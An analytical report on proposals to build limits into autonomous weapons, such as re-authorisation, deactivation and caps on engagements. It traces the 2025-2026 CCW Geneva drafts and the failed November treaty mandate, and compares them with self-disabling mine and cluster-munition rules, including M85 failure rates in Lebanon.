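# Building limits into autonomous weapons: renewed human approval, caps on destructive power, and whether they can work

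## Limits on use and limits built into the weapon

An autonomous weapon, once activated, identifies, selects and attacks targets without a human operator intervening. Governments have discussed such weapons in Geneva for about a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty whose 128 parties decide by consensus. Much of that discussion concerns what the people who use the weapons must understand, what they may order and who answers for the result. Some proposals would also build limits into the weapon itself, either by requiring it to shut down unless a human renews its permission to attack or by barring manufacturers from building it above a set destructive power. No treaty yet imposes either limit on autonomous weapons in general, and a November 2026 conference did not agree on a mandate to negotiate one because the US and Russia opposed it, according to Jurist's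 *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

### What counts as an autonomous weapon

On 4 September 2026 the CCW's group of governmental experts adopted a report that includes a working definition of lethal autonomous weapon systems in paragraph 25. The definition covers any combination of weapons and technological components "operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target, resulting in loss of life, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a post on the European Journal of International Law's blog, EJIL:Talk!, goes through this wording phrase by phrase.

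A loitering munition, an expendable armed drone that waits over an area before striking, illustrates the three verbs. Suppose a crew launches one over ten kilometres of road and sets it to look for tanks. The munition identifies a tank when its software matches a shape in the camera footage to stored images of tanks. When three tanks come into view, it ranks them and selects the nearest. It then engages that tank by diving and exploding its warhead. Nobody on the crew approved that particular tank as a target. *Target profiles* (Moyes, 2019) describes the same sequence as sensor, analysis and force.

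Target selection matters most in defining an autonomous weapon. Many ordinary missiles steer themselves onto a target after a person has chosen it, and Just Security lists tracking, aiming, timing, homing and detonation among the many tasks in a single engagement. Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), from the law-of-war centre at the US military academy, calls the ability to select a target without human intervention the "definitional core" of an autonomous weapon. Under the US military's directive, a weapon qualifies if it can "select and engage targets" with no further human intervention after activation (Congressional Research Service, 2024).

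The edges of the Geneva definition are less clear. The group's chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, put two understandings on record in a session that the United Nations transcribed. The first is that a weapon is classified by what it can do, whatever its designer intended. On that reading, a loitering munition that can switch between automatic attack and human approval counts as autonomous even when the crew keeps it set to human approval. The second concerns a "specific group of targets". A weapon can fall outside the definition if the people planning the attack have chosen the group it will attack, such as a particular formation, but it remains within the definition if they have named only a category, such as tanks, and the weapon finds the targets that belong to it.

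An older American missile shows how hard it can be to separate a weapon's design from its use. The US Army designed ATACMS to carry six submunitions up to 190 miles, according to the think tank CNAS (2021), and each submunition could search for and attack an armoured vehicle by itself. The missile does not seem to be an autonomous weapon when an officer fires it at a column already picked out, but it is one when the officer fires it at an area where tanks might turn up. Its capabilities are the same in both cases, which is hard to reconcile with a definition based on capability. Any treaty that requires built-in features in "autonomous weapons" would have the same problem, because a manufacturer has to know when designing a weapon whether the rule applies.

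### What the law already requires of an attack

The law of armed conflict, or international humanitarian law, applies to these weapons as it does to any other. Three of its rules come up constantly. *Distinction* requires attackers to target only combatants, military objectives, and civilians who are taking a direct part in the fighting. *Proportionality* forbids an attack if the civilian harm the attacker should expect would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. *Precautions in attack* requires those who plan and carry out an attack to do what is feasible to verify the target and reduce civilian harm, and to call off the attack if it turns out to be unlawful.

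All three require people to make judgements about a particular place and moment. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), an earlier draft of the expert group's text, states that the law places obligations on states, parties to a conflict and individuals, "not on machines". A machine that misfires has therefore broken no law. Someone may have broken the law by launching it, but that would be decided afterwards, too late to stop the machine.

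### Three kinds of rule, one munition

A treaty could deal with the loitering munition over the road in three different ways.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), proposes to ban the class of autonomous weapons that are triggered by a person's presence, proximity or contact, or whose target profile (the pattern of sensor data that the software treats as a target) represents people. The ban would apply to a munition whose stored images include the outline of a soldier on foot, whichever army used it and on any battlefield, but not to one that stores only images of tanks. Because the proposal covers weapons "designed or used" in the forbidden way, a crew that loaded images of soldiers into a tank-hunting munition would also break the rule.

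A rule on use leaves the munition legal but restricts what its owner may do with it. The ICRC also wants states to use autonomous weapons only against military objectives by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars, because other objects can change status. A civilian bus carrying soldiers may be a lawful target, but once the soldiers get off and the bus returns to civilian service, a munition still searching for it would strike a civilian object. Under this rule, a commander may use the same munition against the tanks but not against the bus.

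The remaining option is a design mandate, a legal rule that requires or forbids a feature of the weapon itself. The December 2025 draft included one, under which states should ensure that autonomous weapons can be deactivated "in a timely manner" and/or have a mechanism for self-destruction, self-neutralisation or self-deactivation. Self-destruction destroys the munition automatically. Self-neutralisation makes it inoperable without destroying it, and self-deactivation makes it inoperable by irreversibly exhausting an essential part, such as a battery. Because of the "and/or", a working stop command alone would have been enough. A stricter mandate might require every loitering munition to carry a timer that disarms it after thirty minutes. A munition without the timer would break that rule even in storage, before anyone had given an order.

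The same limit can often take either of the last two forms. Under the 2025 draft, states were to restrict an operation's duration and geographical scope, the types of target and the number of engagements (an engagement is one attack on one target, or on one group of targets that a human has chosen). The draft did not specify whether states should do this through orders or hardware. A thirty-minute limit, for example, could be written into an operations order or built into the weapon's circuitry. *Key Elements of a Treaty on Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2019), by the advocacy coalition Stop Killer Robots, similarly separates features embedded in the weapon, such as a human's ability to intervene after activation, from operational limits on time, area and targets. The final 2026 report dropped references to design and development, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends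 with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026).

### Limits on time and limits on destruction

There are two kinds of design mandates for autonomous weapons. One limits how long a weapon is authorised to attack. The simplest version is a fixed timer. A more demanding version is re-authorisation, in which the weapon's permission to attack ends unless a human renews it. The authorisation period is how long one approval lasts. When it runs out, the weapon must enter a safe state, for example by disarming, landing, flying home or destroying itself.

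Ireland gave a good short reason for limits of this kind at the August 2026 session of the expert group. The transcript, United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), records its delegate saying that the operator's assessment of the target degrades as a system operates for longer and over a wider area. For example, a crew could launch a munition at noon knowing that there were tanks on a road, but refugees could have joined the tanks by two o'clock. A short authorisation period forces someone to check the target again, or at least gives them an occasion to.

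The other family of limits caps how much the weapon can destroy. These limits can apply to explosive mass, yield, range, size or number of attacks. They reduce the damage a mistaken attack can do but don't make one less likely.

Renewed approval and caps on destructive power can work together to limit the harm from a failure. Suppose a reusable armed drone can strike once every ten minutes and each approval lasts an hour. If its software fails just after an approval and nobody can reach it, it can carry out about six wrongful strikes before its permission ends. Shortening the approval to thirty minutes would cut that to about three. A cap of two engagements per approval would cut it to two, however long the approval lasts, and a smaller warhead would reduce the harm from each strike. A loitering munition is destroyed in its first attack, so a cap on destruction would have to limit its warhead,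 its range or how many munitions a unit may launch together.

### The case for building limits in

A rule on use works only if a person knows it, remembers it and chooses to follow it. A built-in limit does not depend on this at the moment of attack, so it can constrain people and machines that a rule on use would not.

Careless commanders are the most common case. An officer launches the munition, becomes absorbed in another fight and forgets an order to recall it after thirty minutes. A built-in timer would disarm it anyway. A malfunction is harder to deal with because the crew may be unable to correct it even if they are watching closely. If the radio link fails while the software is mistaking lorries for tanks, the crew cannot send a correction, but if the weapon needs renewed permission to attack, that permission will expire without a message from them.

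Limits built into a weapon can also help if it is stolen. The ICRC warns, based on experience with other weapons, that states and armed groups may acquire, modify or misuse anti-personnel autonomous weapons. People who steal weapons are unlikely to follow the laws of war, but a captured munition that needs a fresh approval is of little use to somebody who cannot give one. A thief who also takes the control station, however, may be able to renew the approval. A small warhead is a more reliable safeguard because it limits the weapon's destructive power whoever holds it, unless somebody replaces the warhead.

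Rules that require built-in limits also have the advantage that an inspector could in principle check a weapon in a depot in peacetime, while breaches of a rule on use come to light only after an attack, if at all. States have already accepted built-in limits for some mines and submunitions.

### The case against

Neither a timer nor a cap on explosive mass can apply the three rules on attack. A timer cannot detect whether the soldiers have left the bus. Explosive mass does not determine whether an attack is legal, since a one-kilogram charge aimed at a civilian breaks the rule of distinction, while a very large bomb dropped on a warship far out at sea may break no rule. Stop Killer Robots argues that weighing proportionality takes human judgement, which machines lack. If that is true of advanced targeting software, it is even more true of a timer.

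This objection is decisive against replacing rules on use with design mandates, but much weaker against adding the mandates as a backstop. A built-in limit can be useful even if it cannot distinguish between situations, as a household fuse is.

A more serious objection is that software can be changed. In a modern munition, the authorisation period, permitted area, target list and maximum number of attacks may all be settings in a file. Anyone who can update the file can change these limits, perhaps across a whole arsenal, without physically altering any weapon. Physical limits such as fuel, battery life and the space available for explosive take more work to change, but engineers with a workshop can change them too. How well software limits protect against thieves therefore depends on how hard it is for a thief to change the settings. These limits offer very little protection against a government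 that decides in wartime to lift them, because its own engineers control the settings.

A design mandate must also specify what it applies to. EJIL:Talk! describes networks in which one sensor finds a target, another node confirms it and a third fires, with the roles shifting as circumstances change. It argues that, under paragraph 25, the combination that makes up the autonomous weapon is not fixed and cannot always be determined in advance. A lawmaker who wants a thirty-minute timer would have to say which device in such a network should contain it. Stop Killer Robots addressed a related problem in 2019 when it proposed that a treaty's general obligation should govern conduct rather than specific technology, so that drafters would not have to predict how the technology would develop.

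Some governments object to fixed standards whatever their technical merits. At a September 2026 meeting, transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Russia said that states should decide for themselves the specific forms and methods of human control. The United States has argued that fixed formulas for human control could unnecessarily restrict legitimate military capabilities, according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026). Yet the American directive on autonomous weapons, reproduced by CNAS (2023), applies to design and development as well as use, and the Congressional Research Service notes that it requires controls that trained operators can readily understand. The United States evidently accepts rules on how these weapons are designed but objects to other states writing them.

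### Four tests for a built-in limit

Whether a limit is worth requiring depends on four questions, and a good answer to one does not make up for a bad answer to another.

A built-in shutdown feature can fail in two ways. It can leave the weapon able to attack after its permission has ended (a failed shutdown), or it can stop the weapon when the operator wanted it to continue (an unintended shutdown). Reducing one of these risks may increase the other, so a single reliability figure is hard to interpret without knowing which failure it counts.

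Building limits into a weapon makes it more expensive and heavier, and can also lose battles. A munition that disarms over its target because an enemy has jammed the radio link does nothing to protect its own side, and armies will resist a rule that lets the enemy switch off their weapons.

Whether a limit can be removed depends on who is trying. A militia that has stolen a crate of the weapons may be unable to remove a limit that the factory that made them could remove in an afternoon.

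A state that accepts a cap wants to know that its rivals have accepted it too, but it cannot see from outside whether their weapons contain a limit that exists only in code. In September 2026, Türkiye stated for the record that nothing in the expert group's report should require states to share source code or training data, which an inspector of a software limit would most want to see.

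## What states have proposed, and what the 2026 Geneva text kept

Governments came closest to agreeing on built-in limits in a draft dated 18 December 2025. This was a version of the rolling text, a set of possible treaty elements that Robert in den Bosch, chair of the CCW expert group, revised from 2024 to 2026. The UN's disarmament office, UNODA (2026), lists four later versions: another rolling text on 5 June 2026, a draft final report on 7 July, a revised draft on 3 September and the final report. The June text kept most of the limits, but several were gone from the final report, which the group adopted on 4 September.

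### The December 2025 draft

Under paragraph 7 in the third part of the GGE on LAWS draft, states "should ensure" human judgement and control over autonomous weapons "through, inter alia, the following measures". It lists five. "Should" makes them recommendations, whereas the same part of the draft prohibits some uses of these weapons outright. "Inter alia" ("among other things") makes them examples, so a state could argue that it controls its weapons in some other way.

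One of the five measures asks states to operate the weapons under a responsible chain of command, with a human assessing the legal obligations. The other four concern what the weapons can do or where they may do it.

Under the draft, those responsible for a weapon should be able to anticipate and control its effects, partly through the limits on targets, time, area and engagements already described. The draft gives no figures for these limits, so a state could restrict all four and still let a weapon patrol an entire sea for six months and attack five hundred ships.

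*Mission parameters* are the settings that people give the weapon before a mission, such as its targets and search area. The weapon should not be able to modify them "significantly" without human intervention, including through machine learning during the mission. The other limits depend on this one, because a one-hour limit would not constrain a weapon that could change it to two. But the draft does not define "significantly", so it is unclear whether, for example, a munition could move its search area by 500 metres to follow a convoy.

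*Deactivation.* The "and/or" in this clause lets a state supply either a stop command or an automatic mechanism. A stop command is useless if the radio link fails, and a crew with only a timer could not call off an attack before the timer ran out. The clause calls for "timely" deactivation but does not specify how fast that is.

States should keep the weapon within a defined perimeter and use it only against military objects. The limit on targets is looser than the Red Cross's "by nature" test, which would rule out attacking a bus carrying soldiers.

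The next paragraph of the draft says that states "must" take all this into account in the design, development and use of the weapons. This connects the list to the manufacturer, but only weakly, because a state can take a recommendation into account and then decide against it.

None of the clauses requires re-authorisation. Suppose a commander launches a reusable armed drone for a 24-hour patrol over a fixed stretch of desert, with permission to attack up to twelve tanks, and can stop it by radio. The drone could satisfy every measure on the list without anyone renewing its permission between the first attack and the twelfth. The draft includes two parts of re-authorisation, a limit on duration and a way to stop the weapon, but no rule that the weapon must stop when its time runs out unless a human approves more.

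### Where the ideas came from

The official rule closest to re-authorisation is in Directive 3000.09, the US Defense Department's policy on autonomous weapons. The January 2023 version requires that a weapon be able to complete its engagements within a time frame and geographic area that fit the intentions of its commander and operator. If it cannot, it must end the engagement or obtain further input from the operator before continuing. For example, a loitering munition given forty minutes over ten kilometres of road would have to end its engagement after forty minutes or obtain further input from its operator.

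That connects the time limit to a human decision, unlike the Geneva draft. But the directive sets no maximum period, so the commander could have given the munition six hours. It is also only a policy, so the department can rewrite it without a vote in Congress. On 4 June 2026, Senator Mark Kelly introduced a bill, the U.S. Senate's *To establish requirements for human judgment in the use of force* (2026), that would put broadly similar requirements into law.

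The deactivation clause appears to combine two older ideas. In 2021 the Red Cross recommended limits on targets, duration, area and scale, and human supervision that allows people to intervene and deactivate the weapon in time. In a 2022 working paper, China listed the impossibility of terminating a weapon once it has started as one characteristic of an unacceptable autonomous weapon. Both wanted a human to be able to stop the weapon. Draft articles that the United States and several allies submitted in 2023 instead listed self-destruction, self-deactivation and self-neutralisation among the possible measures, and these work without a human. The "and/or" in the 2025 draft included both groups' ideas without making either one mandatory.

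### A minimum or a menu

The group debated the measures on 1 September 2026, three days before its final session ended. By then, campaigners were trying to keep the provisions already in the draft. *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a statement published by Human Rights Watch, urged states to adopt the draft as it stood or in a stronger form. Its list of points to keep included engagement limits, human control over changes to targets and mission parameters, and the ability to deactivate the weapon.

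In the United Nations transcript of the debate, delegations disagreed mainly about whether states would have to take the measures. Few argued that the measures were useless. Israel wanted the list to begin with the words "can include, where appropriate", and Australia said it could not support wording that required the measures in all circumstances. Canada did not regard them as existing or cumulative obligations. The ICRC considered all of them necessary. It pointed out that the text set no maximum area or time and that some clauses called only for users to be *able* to limit or deactivate a weapon. It argued that making such a modest baseline optional would make it meaningless.

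Pakistan said that the list was not "a menu from which states may select according to convenience". It asked that, if the measures could not be mandatory, the text at least not call them optional. The chair's compromise more or less did this, and Norway praised it as "quite clever" because it neither made the measures mandatory nor called them optional.

This argument reflects a disagreement about what the law of war requires. Israel holds that the law requires an attack to be lawful but lets the attacker choose how to achieve that. On this view, a duty to use a particular means would be new law. Russia told a United Nations meeting later in September that it saw no convincing arguments for additional restrictions, and that the weapons had big advantages that could reduce harm. Türkiye likewise said that references to control and human judgement create no standard beyond existing law.

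The American position is similar. In March 2026, according to the Lieber Institute, the US delegation rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. On 1 September, however, it objected that the draft was too weak in one place, because the law requires people to limit a weapon's effects where necessary, not just to be able to do so. The United States regarded a chain of command, an assessment of the expected effects and measures to limit civilian harm as always necessary, but not deactivation, because it is sometimes not feasible.

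Pakistan gave the best answer to the American wording by distinguishing care, which is a standard of conduct, from capacity, which is an ability to act. If the rule requires only care, a commander who was diligent before launch has complied even if nobody could have stopped the weapon afterwards. This is the main difference between a rule on use and a design mandate. An investigator can assess an officer's care without examining the weapon, but must examine it to know whether anyone could have stopped it.

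### Whether one decision at launch is enough

The wording before the delegates on 1 September allowed humans to exercise control directly or indirectly, provided they determined from the attack's anticipated effects that it would comply with the law. Norway objected that a single decision before activation could then be enough. The duty of constant care in Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires people to reassess an attack as circumstances change. Ireland proposed adding that humans must remain able to act on their judgement "throughout the operation of the system".

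Singapore replied that this would be impossible in air defence, where missiles arrive within seconds and a person has no time to intervene. Finland added that every weapon has a point after which its user can no longer abort the attack. Norway answered that the proposal did not call for constant control. If the law requires a judgement at some point, people must be able to apply that judgement to the weapon at that point.

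Singapore's example is a good argument against requiring human approval of each shot, but a weak one against renewed approval, since a crew could authorise an air-defence battery for an hour and let it fire within seconds during that hour. Finland's point is also compatible with renewed approval, because the moment needed to decide would come between attacks rather than in the last second of one.

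Norway also brought re-authorisation into the debate by name. It wanted the chair to restore a reference to the number of engagements, which he had cut from his latest proposal. Its delegate argued that capping how many attacks a weapon may make before it needs "some kind of reauthorization" is a practical way to keep the weapon's actions in line with what its commander intended. A drone, for example, might make two attacks and then have to wait for a human to approve more. A later section considers how well such limits work.

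Nigeria and the ICRC also wanted the number of engagements restored, and the ICRC said Portugal, Ireland and Egypt had asked for the same. Norway accepted that the broader phrase "scale of operation" already covered it, but wanted the text to be concrete. Denmark welcomed the deletion. China wanted to remove duration and geographical scope as well, leaving only the types of targets, arguing that different battles call for different measures.

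### Changing the mission and stopping the weapon

Israel, China and the United States all objected to the clause on mission parameters. By September, the clause provided that the weapon could not substantially modify its parameters unless a human carried out or authorised the change. Israel argued that a system may lawfully update itself within limits people have already set, with no human involved at the time. It proposed to rule out only changes made "in a way that would violate IHL". China worried that the clause could amount to requiring constant human control, and the United States found it problematic practically and legally.

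Belgium thought the clause was too permissive because the draft let any human approve the change, including an employee of the manufacturer far from the battlefield. Belgium proposed specifying "a human operating the system".

Israel's alternative would have changed the test completely. Under the chair's wording, an engineer could check before deployment whether the software blocks unapproved changes, whereas Israel's test would depend on whether a particular change led to a breach of the law, which often becomes clear only after the attack. The objection about updates still has some force. A munition that changes course to avoid a storm is altering its plan, and few people would want an officer to approve every such correction. The drafters could have answered the objection by listing the parameters that matter, such as target type, area and time, and leaving out navigation.

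The deactivation clause had already changed by the time of the debate. The United Arab Emirates described it as saying that the weapon can be deactivated or neutralised in a timely manner, and Human Rights Watch's summary was similar. Neither mentioned the December draft's built-in mechanisms, which seem to have been removed. If so, a general ability to stop the weapon had replaced the choice between a stop command and an automatic mechanism.

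The United States objected to the word "timely" because the law of war does not set time limits in the abstract. It proposed language modelled on the CCW's rules for mines, under which states would take measures "to the extent feasible" to neutralise or deactivate a weapon when it "no longer serves the military purpose for which it was activated". This wording would not require a crew to stop a munition that is still searching for tanks, even if refugees have since filled the road, because the munition still serves its military purpose. The United States also proposed a separate measure on redirecting, suspending or cancelling an engagement, to the extent feasible, to address the gap between decision and attack that Ireland had raised.

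China came closer to proposing a design requirement. It wanted the text to say that, when states develop these weapons, "appropriate deactivation and self-destruction capabilities should be incorporated as needed". China added that some small systems already deactivate automatically when they lose their connection. The words "as needed" would have let each state decide whether its weapons needed these capabilities, but the proposal indicates that at least one major military power regards them as ordinary engineering.

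### What the final report kept

On 3 September the chair circulated a revised draft without the paragraph under which states were to refrain from manufacturing, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring autonomous weapons that cannot be used lawfully. According to the United Nations transcript for that day, he explained that some delegations would not accept "shall", which implies a treaty, while "should" risked weakening existing obligations. He therefore left the subject to any future negotiations. Austria and Brazil said they regretted its removal.

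Any design mandate will meet the same difficulty. Drafters can often write "must" in a rule on use without creating a new obligation, because the rule restates what the law already requires of an attack. The law has no general requirement for a timer or a cap on engagements, so a state that refuses new obligations will refuse "must" there.

Switzerland called the revised draft the minimum needed for moving forward and warned that further deletions would put the whole package at risk. Further deletions followed. The draft of 3 September still had a paragraph on whether the weapons are predictable and explainable, but according to Human Rights Watch the adopted report does not mention predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability. It also applies only international humanitarian law, where the draft had referred to international law more broadly, and it omits ethical considerations,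 design and development.

*‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026), an article in the South Korean weekly Hankyoreh 21, compares the June text with the final report. It reports that Russia, India and Israel had complained that terms such as traceability were unclear. The University of Nottingham's delegate proposed defining traceability as recording, preserving and reconstructing the weapon's inputs, outputs and actions. Without such records, it would be hard to check whether a limit had worked. According to the article, the final report also no longer includes the limit on the number of engagements, the ban on using weapons whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit, or the review of modified weapons.

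It is less certain whether the clause on mission parameters was deleted. Hankyoreh 21 says it was, but Türkiye gave its interpretation of paragraph 36D on the evening of 4 September, shortly before the group adopted the report. According to a United Nations transcript, Türkiye understood the paragraph not to rule out autonomous functions, including navigation and self-protection, within mission parameters that a human has already authorised. Türkiye would have had no reason to say this if the clause had already been deleted. The numbering also suggests that the clause survived, since it appears to have been 37D in the previous day's draft and the paragraphs had since moved up by one.

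Some provision on mission parameters was therefore still in the text that evening. Delegates may have deleted it in the last few hours, or the final report may still mention mission parameters but no longer require a human to carry out or approve each material change, the requirement Hankyoreh 21 describes as lost. The second explanation reconciles the two accounts and seems somewhat more likely. But a direct comparison of the published texts is better evidence than a statement made before the last edits, so it would be unwise to treat the human-approval requirement as agreed.

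The deactivation clause probably stayed in the text. Neither Human Rights Watch nor Hankyoreh 21 lists it among the cuts, and the chair did not mention it when he summarized the main changes in his draft of 3 September. This evidence is indirect and does not show whether "timely" remained or was replaced by the American wording, "to the extent feasible". Either way, the group did not agree that every autonomous weapon needs an automatic mechanism, let alone one that depends on renewed approval.

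The final report applies fewer limits, but it may apply them to more systems because its definition of the weapons may be broader. The June text covered "functionally integrated" components, while the final report covers components "operating together". The chair said the meaning is substantially the same. EJIL:Talk! doubts this, because parts of a loose network can operate together even if nobody designed them as a single weapon.

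None of these limits is binding. The report only recommends that the CCW's parties consider and endorse its elements. Türkiye joined the consensus on the understanding that the elements create no new legal obligations, and said that the group's work should not become the basis for a binding instrument. Austria complained that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute, but it still wanted the elements to serve as the basis for negotiating a protocol, which is the CCW's form of binding treaty on a particular weapon.

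### The November decision

More states supported Austria's side than opposed it. In September 2025 Brazil spoke for 42 countries that considered the rolling text a sufficient basis for negotiations, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). A year later Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour of negotiating, including 70 of the CCW's 128 parties. But the consensus rule lets a single party stop negotiations from starting, even when a majority wants them.

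The Seventh Review Conference, held in Geneva in November 2026, started from a proposal to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028. A clear majority supported the proposal, while a dozen states backed a one-year deadline. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the wording weakened. By Thursday evening, all the operative parts were in square brackets, which diplomats use to mark text they have not agreed on. On Friday the protocol became a "framework protocol", a term nobody seemed able to explain, and that night it became "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements".

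At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, the proposed text still read "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By 3:30 a.m. both had been removed, and the conference decided to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

The parties could still make the instrument a binding protocol, but they would have to agree on that later by consensus. It could also end up as a political declaration that recommends good practice. Whether it is binding matters more for a design mandate than for most rules on use, because commanders are already forbidden to attack civilians, regardless of what states decide in Geneva, while manufacturers have no international duty to fit a timer until states create one. The 2028 deadline was part of the proposal that failed.

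Løvold, a critic of the outcome, concludes that states that want binding rules will have to pursue them outside the CCW. A treaty made elsewhere would not need Russian or American consent, but it would not bind either country unless that country joined. Russia had already said in September that taking the subject to another forum would be counterproductive.

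## Mines and submunitions that must disable themselves

States first agreed in 1907 that some weapons must disable themselves. Under Article 1 of Hague Convention VIII, a contact mine drifting freely at sea must become harmless within an hour after the person who laid it stops controlling it. An anchored mine must become harmless as soon as it breaks loose from its mooring, and a torpedo once it has missed its target.

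These rules dictate how the weapons are built, because nobody can disarm a torpedo by hand after it has missed. The rule on drifting mines also resembles re-authorisation, because its one-hour limit starts when human control ends rather than when the mines enter the water. A crew that stays with its mines may therefore keep them armed all day.

The convention achieved little directly. It applies only if every country fighting in the war has joined, so a single non-member frees the others from its rules. According to *1907 Hague Convention VIII*, a legal history of the treaty, it has never strictly applied in any war since 1907, although it has influenced customary law. States that owned older mines promised to convert them "as soon as possible", with no deadline. The convention also covers only mines that explode on contact, not modern mines that sense a passing ship. A rule for autonomous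 weapons could become outdated in the same way if it named one technology, such as a radio link.

### The 1996 limits on scattered mines

The CCW's mines protocol, published as the United Nations' *Protocol II as amended on 3 May 1996* (1996), limits how often anti-personnel mines scattered by artillery or aircraft may fail to disable themselves. Under its technical annex, manufacturers must design these mines so that no more than 10% of those activated fail to self-destruct within 30 days. Each mine must also have a back-up self-deactivation feature, such as a battery that runs down. With both mechanisms, no more than one activated mine in a thousand may still work as a mine after 120 days.

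Suppose an army scatters 10,000 of these mines and all of them activate. On day 30, the protocol allows up to 1,000 to remain unexploded and still working. On day 120, it allows up to ten that still work. If 1,000 remain after day 30, the batteries must therefore disable at least 990 of them. If a manufacturer's self-destruct mechanism left only 100, the back-up could fail in one mine out of ten and still comply. The protocol sets no separate limit for the ninety days in between, so a farmer who returns on day 60 could legally face 1,000 live mines in a field.

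Mines that soldiers lay by hand must have the same built-in limits unless the army puts them inside a marked and fenced area, monitors the area, and clears the mines before leaving.

The rule for scattered anti-vehicle mines is much looser. They need an effective self-destruct or self-neutralisation mechanism and a back-up only "to the extent feasible", and the rule sets no percentages or number of days. The back-up should disable the mine once it no longer serves the military purpose for which the army placed it. The United States adapted this wording for autonomous weapons in September 2026, so its proposal was modelled on the weakest of the protocol's standards for scattered mines. That standard proved difficult to tighten. According to a United Nations working text, a mine's "active life" was one of the two most controversial issues in talks on anti-vehicle mines in 2006.

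States could also wait up to nine years before applying the limits to anti-personnel mines they had already produced. The protocol sets no test procedure and creates no inspectorate. Its parties tell one another what steps they have taken to meet the technical requirements, and consult if there is a problem. It had 107 parties in mid-2025, according to the United Nations treaty register.

### The exemption in the Convention on Cluster Munitions

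A cluster munition is a shell, rocket or bomb that opens in the air and scatters smaller explosive charges, called submunitions or bomblets. The Convention on Cluster Munitions, which states adopted in Dublin in May 2008, forbids its parties to use, make, store or transfer them. Article 2(2)(c) leaves out some weapons that find their own targets. The treaty text in the UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Convention on Cluster Munitions* (2010) sets five conditions for this exemption, and a weapon must meet all of them:

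- The munition contains fewer than ten explosive submunitions.
- Each submunition weighs more than four kilograms.
- The designers built each submunition to detect and engage a single target object.
- Each has an electronic self-destruction mechanism.
- Each has an electronic self-deactivating feature.

A weapon that meets all five conditions is not a cluster munition under the treaty, and a state may build, sell and use it under the ordinary law of war. If it fails any of them, parties to the treaty may not even stockpile it. The December 2025 draft on autonomous weapons was much more lenient, because it would have accepted a stop command alone.

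The weapons that benefit are mostly sensor-fuzed shells. A gun fires the shell over an area where the crew expects armoured vehicles, and the shell releases a few submunitions that scan the ground as they descend. If a submunition's sensors detect something that matches a vehicle, the submunition fires at it. If they detect nothing, the submunition should destroy itself, and if that fails, its battery should run down. Nobody approves the particular vehicle. Like the ATACMS submunitions, such a weapon seems to meet the Geneva group's working definition when the crew has chosen only an area and a type of target.

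Article 2(2)(c) is therefore already a design mandate for weapons that select their own targets, although it is written as a definition. Its third condition requires the ability to find a target. The drafters in Dublin were comparing sensor-fuzed submunitions with bomblets that fall over a wide area and explode on whatever they hit. In the Geneva talks, by contrast, the ability to find a target is the reason for regulating the weapons.

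The treaty says the conditions are meant to avoid both indiscriminate effects over an area and the risks from unexploded submunitions. The limit of nine submunitions serves the first purpose, and it builds a cap on engagements into the hardware because each submunition can attack only once. The fourth and fifth conditions serve the second purpose by requiring each submunition to have two ways to disable itself. The minimum weight serves both purposes by ruling out small bomblets, which designers can pack into a shell by the dozen and a child can pick up. A later section considers whether a minimum weight would make sense for drones.

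The article leaves out much that a rule on autonomous weapons would need. It sets no maximum failure rate, no deadline for self-destruction, and no limit on the area a submunition may search, and it gives humans no role after firing. "Target object" could mean a bus as easily as a tank, so a submunition whose software confuses the two might meet every condition. The conditions limit how many wrong targets one shell can hit and how long its remains stay dangerous, but they do little to prevent a submunition from attacking the wrong vehicle.

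The article does have the practical advantage that legislators can copy it. Canada's statute, published on the Justice Canada site, repeats it almost word for word. A prosecutor can count and weigh submunitions without having to prove how often they fail in battle, which has proved very hard to establish.

### What the M85 did in tests and in Lebanon

During the negotiations, some governments wanted a much simpler exemption. Britain proposed banning only cluster munitions whose bomblets had no fail-safe mechanism, and others wanted to add a maximum failure rate, such as 1%. Both proposals relied on the reputation of the M85, an Israeli bomblet that weighs 292 grams. Experts widely regarded it as the most reliable self-destructing bomblet, and it was the only one with a documented combat record.

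*M85* (King, Dullum and Østern, 2007) compared that record with test results. Colin King is a former British bomb-disposal officer, Ove Dullum was chief scientist at Norway's defence research establishment, and Grethe Østern worked for Norwegian People's Aid, a mine-clearance charity that opposes cluster munitions. The charity published the study, and the Norwegian government paid for it.

In 2006, Norway tested the M85 bomblet by firing 9,408 of them onto flat, hard gravel at its Hjerkinn range, where optical and acoustic instruments recorded the explosions. In southern Lebanon, where Israel had fired M85s during that year's war, clearance teams searched strike sites on and below the surface. Each shell holds 49 bomblets, so the researchers could estimate how many had fallen by counting spent shell parts. They could calculate a failure rate at three sites.

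| Where | Bomblets | Duds | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hjerkinn range, Norway | 9,408 | 104 | 1.11% |
| Site 804, Lebanon | at most 196 | at least 19 | at least 9.6% |
| Site 805, Lebanon | 147 | 17 | 11.5% |
| Site 601 Alpha, Lebanon | 49 | 6 | 12.2% |

The failure rate in Lebanon was about ten times the rate in the test. It would have been higher if the researchers had included shells that opened too low or not at all. At site 601 Alpha, they left out three such shells with 43 duds between them. With those shells included, a quarter of the bomblets at the site had failed.

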